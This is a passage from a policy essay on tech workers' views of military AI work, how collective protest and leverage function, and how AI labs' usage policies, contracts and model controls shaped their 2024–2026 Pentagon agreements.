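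Many of CSET's respondents apparently did not know that their employer did defense work. Just over half said they had worked for an organization with Pentagon contracts, but most of those meant a past job, and only roughly a quarter of all respondents said their current employer had such contracts. Federal records showed that 63 percent worked for a company that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Some of those contracts may have ended, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. Only 17 percent said they always knew who was funding their projects.

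### Tech workers and the public

No survey has asked tech workers and the public the same questions about particular military tasks. The closest comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, who compared their survey of AI researchers with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that included similar questions. Both groups rated how much they trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 for no trust to 3 for a great deal. The public gave the US military an average of 1.56, one of its highest scores, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. Only 56 researchers rated the military, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, at 1.74 to 1.06. Aiken and colleagues compared AI professionals with the same public survey and also found that the professionals had less confidence in the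 military.

The public is still concerned about autonomous weapons. When asked how important it was to develop treaties against their misuse, also on a scale from 0 to 3, the public gave an average rating of 2.58 and the researchers 2.47. The two groups disagreed much more about the military than about these weapons.

Pollsters surveyed the public again during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned a poll of 1,976 American adults on February 25. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), two-thirds said tech companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used even when the government disagrees, and 53 percent said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as autonomous weapons. Almost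 four in five wanted a human to make the final decision to use lethal force. But 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many were probably forming an opinion as they answered. A few weeks later, nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

No comparable survey of tech workers or AI researchers from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The closest substitutes are reader and listener polls. The podcast The Artificial Intelligence Show got 91 responses to a poll of its audience, which it called informal and unscientific. A clear majority sided with Anthropic. HackerNoon's *$14 Billion or Your Soul* (2026) reports that readers of a technology site also strongly favored the company. Respondents chose to take part in these polls because they followed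 the subject, and nobody checked where they worked.

The best evidence about tech workers' views is more than five years old. RAND finished its survey in April 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the release of ChatGPT, the war in Gaza and the large technology layoffs. The invasion may have made engineers friendlier to defense work, and the war in Gaza may have had the opposite effect. Nobody has repeated the surveys, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

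### Why neither surveys nor letters settle the question

Most people who received these surveys ignored them. Suppose a share *r* of the people invited reply, and a share *p* of those who reply hold some view. The share of everyone invited who hold it must lie between

*r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

In CSET's survey, 140 of about 4,000 people (3.5 percent) answered the main question, and about 23 percent of those who answered had a negative view. The share of all 4,000 with a negative view could be anywhere from 1 to 97 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but any narrower estimate depends on assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

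Aiken and colleagues checked whether the people who answered their survey were representative of those they invited. The two groups matched fairly well on location and company size, and removing any mention of defense from the invitation made no clear difference to the response rate. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they could not show whether the majority who didn't respond felt more or less strongly about the Pentagon. Zhang and colleagues' respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, and their work had been cited less, so the most sought-after researchers, whose departure an AI company would fear most, may be missing.

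People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Among the machine learning researchers, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Only a tiny fraction of Google's staff resigned over Maven. The comparison is not direct, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and most of the researchers did not work for a company like Google. Still, the researchers risked nothing by answering, and the survey combined resigning with threatening to resign. In CSET's survey of AI professionals, which covered less alarming projects, few people considered resigning or protesting publicly. Those who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it, which nobody outside the team would notice.

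Signing a protest letter takes some courage, so a signature is better evidence of conviction than an anonymous survey answer, but a missing signature is evidence of almost nothing. Nearly 5 percent of Alphabet's staff signed Google's 2018 letter against Maven, but more may have objected. Some who didn't sign supported the project, while others had never seen the letter, feared for their jobs or disagreed with its demand that Google never build any warfare technology. Letters from organizations are even harder to interpret. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg, a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft urged the companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. But people join unions for many reasons, so this doesn't show how many members agreed.

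Comparing the letter's 5 percent with the 59 percent of researchers who approved of Google's withdrawal therefore does not show that most opponents kept quiet. The first figure covers everyone at one company, including its lawyers and salespeople, and the second covers mostly academics in many countries, so neither describes tech workers as a whole.

The surveys also contain very little on what tech workers believe their colleagues think. CSET came closest, asking 74 people whether their colleagues tended to agree about the implications of their work. Most said yes, but the question did not mention the military. Relatively few respondents chose negative reactions from peers as a drawback of Pentagon projects, which suggests that they did not expect much disapproval, or did not mind it. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about peers' views, and RAND's published key findings do not cover them.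 This leaves open whether engineers who dislike a contract keep quiet because they wrongly think they are alone. To find out, a survey would have to ask people at the same company whether they would work on a particular military project and how many of their colleagues they think would.

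## How do beliefs about the industry's default stance affect employees' leverage?

An employee who dislikes a defense contract can quit, object or keep quiet. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called the first two exit and voice. Exit means leaving a relationship, as when a customer changes brands or an engineer resigns. Voice means staying and trying to repair the relationship by complaining or proposing something better. Exit hurts management but gives it little information, since a company that loses a researcher may blame burnout or a rival's offer. Voice gives management more information, but it takes effort, and many organizations punish it.

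The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen to people who could easily leave, but actual exits can weaken it. If the parents who care most about a public school move their children to private ones, the school loses the people most likely to demand improvements. Hirschman thought loyalty slowed such departures, since people who feel attached to an organization stay longer and try to save it. An engineer who thinks a company has strayed from its principles has a reason to stay and try to restore them, while one who thinks it has always sold to the military may leave or never apply.

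Employees also have to talk to each other before they can confront management together. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell called this talk among equals horizontal voice, and talk addressed to those in charge vertical voice. Google restricted horizontal voice when it closed many of its mailing lists and the internal network where the Maven protest began, which made it harder for staff to organize a complaint.

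Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used labor economics to explain why AI staff had won some early disputes. In that field, bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side if the two fail to agree, while avoiding or withstanding harm oneself. AI companies needed skilled people to keep their products running, and replacements were scarce. Many of the companies sold to consumers, who could turn against them. The staff also shared a culture, since they went to the same conferences and read the same papers. But few belonged to unions, and nondisclosure agreements limited what they could say in public.

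Belfield begins with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that "researchers individually have a lot of power". Seven years later, Alex Turner proposed terms for working with the Pentagon at Hassabis's company and got no answer. AI researchers were still hard to replace, so scarcity alone can't explain the change. Leverage also depends on whether employees expect their colleagues to act and whether managers expect it too.

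### How a letter stalls at ten signatures

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out how much such expectations can matter. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike than tenured teachers would, because a lone striker is easy to punish.

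An open letter works similarly. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) point out in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* that protests are collective but individuals often suffer the consequences. Amazon, for example, fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa after they publicly criticized its handling of Covid-19 and its environmental record.

Suppose 100 employees can all see how many names are on a letter. One will sign whatever the others do, another will sign once there is one name, another once there are two, and so on up to a person who will sign only once there are 99. The first person signs, each new name brings in the next person, and all 100 sign.

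If the employee who would have signed after ten names instead waits for eleven, the letter stops at ten names because nobody else is willing to join at that point. The remaining 90 people never sign. In Granovetter's own example, the person who would have joined after one rioter instead waits for two, which leaves a single rioter. A reporter would describe this crowd very differently from the original, although only one of its 100 members has changed.

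The letter keeps growing only if, at every count *L* from 0 to 99,

number of people with a threshold of *L* or less > *L*

In the altered group, exactly ten people have a threshold of ten or less, so the condition fails when *L* is 10.

Real employees would not line up so neatly. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Let *F* be the share of employees whose threshold is at or below a given level, and let *r* be the share who have signed by a given time. In the next round, everyone whose threshold has been met will sign, so

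*r*(next) = *F*(*r*(now))

If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is 13, two or three people start the letter and all 100 end up signing. If every employee needed to see two more names before signing, raising the average to 27, the letter would stop at three or four signatures, even though nobody's opinion of the contract had changed.

A belief about the industry's default stance could produce that kind of shift, though Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Consider an employee deciding whether to sign a letter that already has 30 names. If she thinks most tech workers oppose military work, the signers look like the first of many. If she thinks most accept it, she may see 30 people whom management will remember. Even if her view of the contract is the same in both cases, she might want far more people to sign before her in the second.

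The example exaggerates how fragile a protest is. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) repeated Granovetter's calculations with people who sometimes act a little too early or too late, and most of the extreme sensitivity to one person's threshold disappeared. Random behavior could also start a protest in a group where everyone was waiting for somebody else to go first. These effects were stronger in larger groups, so one cautious person probably can't stop a letter at a company the size of Google. But the outcome in the simulations depended more on how strongly the group as a whole wanted to act, so a belief that most of the staff share should still matter.

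Nobody has measured how many others must join a protest before a tech worker will. The Maven letter may have grown quickly in its first day because people signed because others had, or because many were ready to sign alone and had only just heard about it. The times of the signatures would not show which without a record of what each person had seen before signing.

### Wrong guesses about colleagues

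Employees can also wrongly believe that most of their colleagues disagree with them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that 60 of 100 employees dislike a contract, and that each would sign a letter if at least 25 others would too. If each of the 60 thinks that only 10 colleagues agree, nobody signs, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. Publishing the results of an anonymous poll could lead them to sign without changing anyone's opinion of the contract.

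Employees who hide their opinions may make opposition to military work seem rarer than it is. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for what people do when they feel pressure to publicly express a preference they don't hold. An engineer who applauds a military contract at a staff meeting to avoid trouble gives colleagues a reason to think that few people oppose it.

Supporters of defense work may be the ones keeping quiet. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, suggest that engineers avoid such work partly because their friends would disapprove. CSET's survey gives this little support, since relatively few AI professionals listed their peers' disapproval as a drawback. But without a survey of what employees think their colleagues believe, we don't know how much they overestimate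 or underestimate support for defense work.

There is better evidence that employees misjudge their own company's conduct. Many of CSET's respondents apparently did not know about their employer's Pentagon contracts, so an engineer who believes their company stays out of defense work may be mistaken.

### Who has to explain, who applies and who would quit

Executives have to justify a military contract when most people think technology companies avoid such work, but when most people think it is normal, the employees who object have to justify themselves, often to a manager who can end the conversation. Protesters understand this and try to establish a norm against military work. In October 2018, when Microsoft employees published a letter against bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract, they cited the people "who took action at Google, Salesforce, and Amazon". Google's managers could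 likewise point to other companies in 2026, when several competitors had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

Some objections to military work depend more than others on what people believe the industry's default is. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected 25 protests over AI reported in the press between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against particular corporate contracts. They found that workers justified having a say in three ways: the technology harmed them, it was the product of their labor, or they knew from working on it what could go wrong. They classed the Maven letter and two letters by Microsoft employees about military contracts as claims about the product of one's labor. An employee who makes that claim is often saying, "I didn't build it for this," and a manager can answer that everyone knows the company sells to the military.

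The force of a technical warning does not depend on anyone's view of the industry's past. In 1986, fourteen AT&T employees and thirty outside computer scientists, organized by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, wrote to President Reagan that the software for his missile shield would be too error-prone to rely on. Pointing out that AT&T had military customers would not have rebutted their argument. But such warnings may lose force as the technology improves, as a protest over the unreliability of Maven's software in its early trials would have.

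In a separate paper, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) compared cases in which workers reported harm from AI. They found that workers with expertise or a strong position in the job market were more likely to get the harm fixed, all else equal. But experts can still lose their jobs. In 2020, Google removed Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its Ethical AI team, after she submitted a paper criticizing the kind of language model its search business relied on.

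The default also affects who takes jobs at these companies. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Karp and Zamiska write that companies like theirs could recruit people who wanted to do something other than finance or consulting. Someone who objects to military work is unlikely to apply to Palantir, so its managers have little reason to fear a protest letter from employees. Companies with civilian reputations hire more people who might object, and some of those people leave. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. As more companies take defense contracts, people with strong objections may avoid the industry altogether, leaving employees who are easier to manage.

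The default affects the threat to quit as well. A threat works only if managers think the employee would carry it out. Let *d* stand for how much an employee dislikes being part of a company's military work, in dollars a year, and *w* for pay. Leaving the present job (1) for another (2) is worthwhile when

*d*₁ − *d*₂ > *w*₁ − *w*₂

If a well-paying competitor refuses defense work, employees who object to such work have a strong reason to move there, and their threat to quit is believable. If they think every major AI company does defense work, they gain almost nothing by moving to another one unless it pays better. People can still leave the industry, and some who resigned in 2026 seem to have acted on principle regardless of the consequences for themselves. But managers who think all their competitors have signed defense contracts will expect few employees to do the same.

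Managers' guess about whether employees will really quit can decide the outcome, even when the cost of replacing them stays the same. Suppose that 20 researchers threaten to resign over a contract that would bring in $20 million in profit, and that replacing each of them would cost $2 million. If managers think there is an 80 percent chance that the researchers mean it, the expected loss is $32 million and the company should drop the contract. If they think the chance is 30 percent, the expected loss is $12 million and the company should sign.

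Employees give up less by refusing a task than by quitting, so managers may find a threat to refuse easier to believe. In June 2018, nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division surprised their superiors by refusing to build an air gap, a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. They could carry out their threat by not writing the code.

Belfield also described staff as "veto players", a political science term for people who must agree before the status quo can change. In 2020 most AI researchers did not work on autonomous weapons. The government and some managers wanted to change that, and Belfield thought they had not expected employees to have a say in the decision. "Veto" was already too strong a word, because Microsoft had kept its headset contract after its employees protested. A veto also only blocks change, and once a company has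 signed a military contract, continuing it is the status quo, so employees who want it to end have to persuade management to act.

### "The Pentagon built the Valley"

Both sides also appeal to history to show which choice is normal. *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Palantir's summary of Karp and Zamiska's book, begins with the claim that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible" and concludes that its engineers must take part in national defense. The argument holds only if government money made the Valley possible, today's companies inherited the benefit, and that benefit created a debt that defense work is the right way to repay.

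The claim about government money is partly true. Military orders sustained the region's early industries, and Karp and Zamiska are right that many people in the industry have forgotten this, but companies paid for most of the work of inventing the chip. Some of Karp and Zamiska's evidence is weaker, such as the spy-satellite equipment that Fairchild Camera and Instrument built, because that company was the East Coast parent of the valley's chip maker.

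They also say that the early engineers were pursuing a national purpose, not chasing trivial consumer products. Some probably were, but Fairchild's founders saw the military as a promising market, and Robert Noyce turned down most of its research money for business reasons. Commercial motives are enough to explain these decisions, even if the founders also had a national purpose.

It is harder to say who inherited the benefit. Google and Facebook grew by selling advertising, but on an internet that began as Pentagon-funded research. Everyone else who uses the internet has benefited from that research too, including companies in Europe and China. Palantir, which received money from the CIA's venture fund and had intelligence agencies as early customers, would owe more under this rule than many of the companies its executives criticize.

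Not every benefit creates a debt. The Air Force paid Fairchild for transistors and received them, and a supplier does not normally owe its customer anything further. Karp and Zamiska have a better argument about research grants and military protection, which are closer to gifts. They write that engineers live under American protection but are "responsible for none of its costs". That is too strong, since engineers and their employers pay taxes, but few engineers serve in the military. This argument about fairness would apply equally to other civilians, such as dentists, so it supports Karp and Zamiska's proposal of universal national service better than a special duty for programmers.

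Even a real debt to the country would not oblige a company to accept a particular contract. A company could repay it with medical research, which Karp and Zamiska also want more of, or with software that protects hospitals from hackers. They argue that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that the same goes for software. But unlike a rifle, a language model supplied for any lawful use can also go to the payroll office or to an analyst searching through Americans' data, and someone can support the Marine's use of it without approving of the analyst's.

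Refusing defense work would also have some precedent in the Stanford protests, the physicists' boycott of missile defense money and the chip makers' gradual shift toward civilian customers.

Karp and Zamiska's strongest argument is that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans do, so the question is who builds them and for what purpose. This is a claim about consequences, so it does not depend on the industry's past work for the military. People can test it case by case by asking how much a particular tool matters and whether another supplier would provide it.

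### "The Valley keeps out of war"

Opponents of defense work sometimes argue the opposite, that technology companies have traditionally stayed out of war, that their employees joined on that understanding, and that a defense contract therefore betrays them.

The industry's own members repeated this mistaken history, which helps explain why people believed it. The venture capitalist who told the New York Times in 2000 that government had never had a role in the region may have been sincere, despite having started there when the government was buying nearly every chip. Most venture capitalists arrived after the military had helped the first chip makers get started, and the companies they backed often had few government customers.

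AMD's denial in 1991 that it was a major military supplier is harder to excuse, since Heinrich reports that it ranked fifth among the Pentagon's direct suppliers of integrated circuits. AMD had an obvious reason to describe itself as a civilian company during the Gulf War protests, though the spokesperson could have meant that it was tiny next to Lockheed, which is true. An engineer who joined after reading the denial would have had the wrong idea of what some of the chips were for.

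The claim about what employees understood is stronger, but it depends on the company. Some of Microsoft's HoloLens developers believed they were making a tool for architects and car designers. Google's weapons pledge was still in force in 2020, so someone who joined that year had a promise from the company and did not need to rely on beliefs about Silicon Valley as a whole. That employee has good reason to feel misled about weapons work, but not about every Pentagon contract, because the pledge allowed other military business.

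A broken promise can entitle employees to an honest explanation, a transfer to other work or a fair way out. But it does not show that the new contract is wrong, any more than a company's long record of military sales shows that its next one is right. The best argument in Google's Maven letter was that a company is responsible for what it builds, and employees at Lockheed could have made the same argument.

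Neither story settles what a company should do. A history of military funding would not make mass surveillance of citizens any better, nor would its absence make software that helps shoot down missiles aimed at a city any worse. A decision about a contract has to rest on what the product will do, who controls it and what would happen if the company refused. History can help answer the last question, and it can show what a company has promised. Beliefs about that history also affect what employees expect of each other, which is why both sides tell these stories.

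### What the buyer expects

Pentagon officials' beliefs about the industry also affect employees' leverage. Belfield thought the government was unprepared for the protests of 2018. An official who expects protests can insist on terms that make it difficult for a supplier to withdraw. The ban on cutting off service in Israel's Nimbus contract is the sort of clause a buyer worried about protests would want. The official can also ask suppliers to give up any say over particular uses, hire several companies for the same job, or favor firms such as Palantir and Anduril, whose staff knew they were joining defense companies.

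Each of these choices reduces employee leverage. When the Pentagon has several suppliers, one company's refusal has little effect on it, and employees have less reason to think a protest would change what the military can do. Strict terms can also produce the resistance that officials fear. An engineer who would gladly help with supply planning may object to a contract that covers every lawful use, and officials will then conclude that engineers were hostile all along. Most of CSET's respondents did not feel negative about Pentagon-funded work, so an official who expected most of them to refuse would have misjudged them.

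Some companies benefit when officials make that mistake. In a book whose preface is dated November 2024, Karp and Zamiska of Palantir wrote that it was not clear whether AI companies would allow military use of their models, and that many were hesitant or opposed to working with the government. Seven months later OpenAI had a Pentagon agreement. Anthropic's Claude reached the military through Palantir itself. Karp and Zamiska may have believed what they wrote, and Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon gave their claim some support. But a buyer who thinks other suppliers might walk away has a reason to pay more for one that promises not to.

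Officials can also wrongly expect no resistance, and they may then react more harshly when it comes. Some critics called Google's decision to leave Maven "treasonous", a word that makes sense only to someone who assumes the company owed the military its work.

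## How do AI labs decide what the military may do with their models?

Fairchild had no say over what its transistors guided after the Air Force received them. But a company that runs a language model on its own servers handles every request, so it can keep setting limits after the sale. AI labs can do this through usage policies, contracts, technical control of the model, and internal review bodies. These methods differ in who can change them and who can see them.

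### Usage policies and contracts

A lab writes and publishes its own usage policy and can change it at any time. The policy may not cover people who get the model from someone else. In 2023 OpenAI banned military use, but the Pentagon was already using its models through Microsoft, which had a license to the technology, according to OpenAI employees cited in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. A lab can also make exceptions for particular customers. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would write some into its contracts with selected government agencies, such as allowing them to analyze foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on weapons, disinformation and censorship.

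A contract is the firmest written limit because neither side can rewrite it alone, but few outsiders can read more than the extracts a lab chooses to publish. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that the Pentagon mostly buys AI prototypes through other transaction agreements, which do not have to appear in the government's public spending database. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had told lawmakers little about its latest AI contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use".

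If a contract allows whatever the law and Pentagon policy allow, the Pentagon can loosen the contract's limits by rewriting its own policy, without the lab signing a new agreement.

### Control of the model itself

A lab's technical control over a model depends first on where the model runs. If it runs on the lab's own cloud servers, the lab can check requests, update filters and cut off access. The lab can do much less once a copy is on the customer's computers. Meta gives up nearly all of this control by publishing its Llama models for anyone to download. Its license prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on an older version of Llama.

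The second question is who controls the filters. Labs train models to refuse some requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. The third is whether the lab has staff on site with security clearances. On a classified network, nobody else from the company can see how the military uses the model. In a March 2026 letter, six senators asked several AI companies whether cleared engineers had any way to alert bosses who lacked clearance (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

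President Trump has since tried to limit this kind of control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, tells national security agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observers largely saw the memorandum as a response to the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic.

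The memo instructs agencies, so it affects the labs mainly through the contracts they sign. It does not define "materially modify". Fixing a bug presumably wouldn't count, but tightening a filter so that the model refuses a task it used to do might. If so, a lab would need the Pentagon's permission to enforce its own red lines more strictly.

### Review inside the company

Executives, ethics reviewers and directors can stop a deal before anyone signs it. In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The public didn't know until Bloomberg reported it in late April, the same week Google signed its classified deal for Gemini.

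The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. Reviewers can judge a drone swarm because they know what it is for. Under a contract for general access to a model, they have no particular project to examine, because the Pentagon chooses the tasks later, on a network they can't see.

Company review bodies also depend on the executives who create them. If management can overrule a body's decisions, its main use is to let executives hear objections early. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then dissolved it just over a week later after employees objected to some of its members.

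### How the labs opened to the military

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or hurt people. A spokesperson said the company wanted clear, general principles and that some national security work fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA.

Meta followed on November 4, 2024, when it opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors, even though its license banned military use. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. It said the model would help officials process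 large amounts of data quickly. A month earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority over authoritarian states.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it had made after the Maven protest, and replaced its list of prohibited uses with general commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

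Within about thirteen months, four companies had loosened or set aside a restriction they had written themselves. Three cited rivalry with authoritarian countries, or the need for democracies to lead, as a reason. They may well have believed it, but the Pentagon was also becoming a promising customer, and their statements don't show how much that influenced them. The restrictions were easy to remove because the companies had never promised them to anyone who could enforce them.

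### The July 2025 contracts

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's award was the one it had won in June. The office said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work. Such software carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

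In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had blacked out many passages, but the rest show that the deals involved much more than selling access to software.

All four labs agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. Officials could brief them on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI, and the labs would report on how their models performed and what they expected future models to do. Their engineers and policy experts would take part in tabletop exercises, where people talk through an imagined crisis. Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics. The contracts also call for refining models for uses such as intelligence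 analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the labs' stated limits are in doubt because Anthropic and OpenAI kept announcing red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention autonomous systems. The criticism has some force, but an autonomous system need not be a weapon; it could be a supply drone that finds its own route. The contract language shows that the labs were willing to work on autonomous systems, but the papers don't specify what they built.

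The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and would rather have independent assessors do it. The labs know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them and then check their answers, since a lab may win a larger contract by overstating what its next model can do.

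### "Any lawful use"

In a memo to senior leaders on January 9, 2026, Hegseth set out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

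This went further than asking the labs for exceptions, since it made the absence of company limits a standard term. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general. Hegseth also wanted the newest models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, which would give a lab a month to test a new model's filters on military requests. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what their makers and users intend.

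xAI was the first of the labs to accept such terms for classified networks, in February 2026. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, after Anthropic had refused, and Google signed in late April.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put several companies' AI on its classified networks. DW counted seven companies that day, and the War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists eight: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements permit "lawful operational use". The Pentagon said that having several suppliers would keep it from depending on any one of them. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, and Warren asked Hegseth how the company had been chosen.

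OpenAI gave the fullest reasons for its deal. It wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI, and that the company had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. It also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs, and it asked officials to offer every lab the same terms. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Google Signs Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Backlash*) that the company was proud to be among the firms supporting national security, and mentioned logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. Tech workers have told researchers that they mind these uses least, but the contract covers many others.

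xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract. In the May release the Pentagon attributed to all eight companies a "conviction that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security", but that is the customer's account of its suppliers' motives.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The papers The Intercept obtained include contract amendment P00003, which lists what OpenAI would deliver to the Pentagon. One item is "OpenAI Mission Models", which the amendment defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government approved an expanded version of P00003 on February 6, 2026.

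OpenAI's spokesperson said that the amendment was an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the final agreement leaves it out. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the government gave several different answers. The news site had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the amendment was the signed version, then told the reporters a few hours later to disregard that. Days afterward, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without saying when. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, a narrower denial than OpenAI's.

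The version dated February 27, which extended the deal to classified networks, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text below it. Releasing that text could settle the dispute. Until then, the first confirmation and the request's exclusion of drafts are evidence against OpenAI, though its firm denial is more credible because the full text may come out in court. The Intercept also has an interest in the dispute, because it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

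The request may have a legitimate purpose. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank drone strike targets, and an analyst who studies bombings would find a model like that close to useless. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". A model that rarely refuses could still run behind separate filters that block particular uses, so the effect would depend on which safeguards OpenAI kept. OpenAI wrote in February that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off".

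The same February 27 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the commands that run operations. Its "System Oversight" section is also blacked out. The papers released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' classified contracts, so this doesn't show that they have weaker oversight.

### What the OpenAI and Google contracts bind the Pentagon to do

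OpenAI has published part of its contract. Google has published none of its own, but The Information, a technology news site, obtained some of the wording, and other outlets quoted it. The Google column below relies on those reports.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon may do | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | The model "shall not be intentionally used" for it | The model "is not intended for" mass surveillance and "should not be used for" it |
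| Autonomous weapons | The model "will not" direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
| If the lab objects | OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it | Google has no right to veto lawful decisions |

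In a contract, "shall not" creates a duty, so the Pentagon would break the contract by ignoring it. "Is not intended for" describes a purpose, and "should not" expresses a hope. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's did not. In Google's contract, the phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes at the end of a sentence about both surveillance and weapons, so on a literal reading Google doesn't object to mass surveillance of Americans that has such oversight and control.

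Google's agreement with the Pentagon gives the company no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. OpenAI and Google both say they have the same red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), but that does not mean their contracts are the same.

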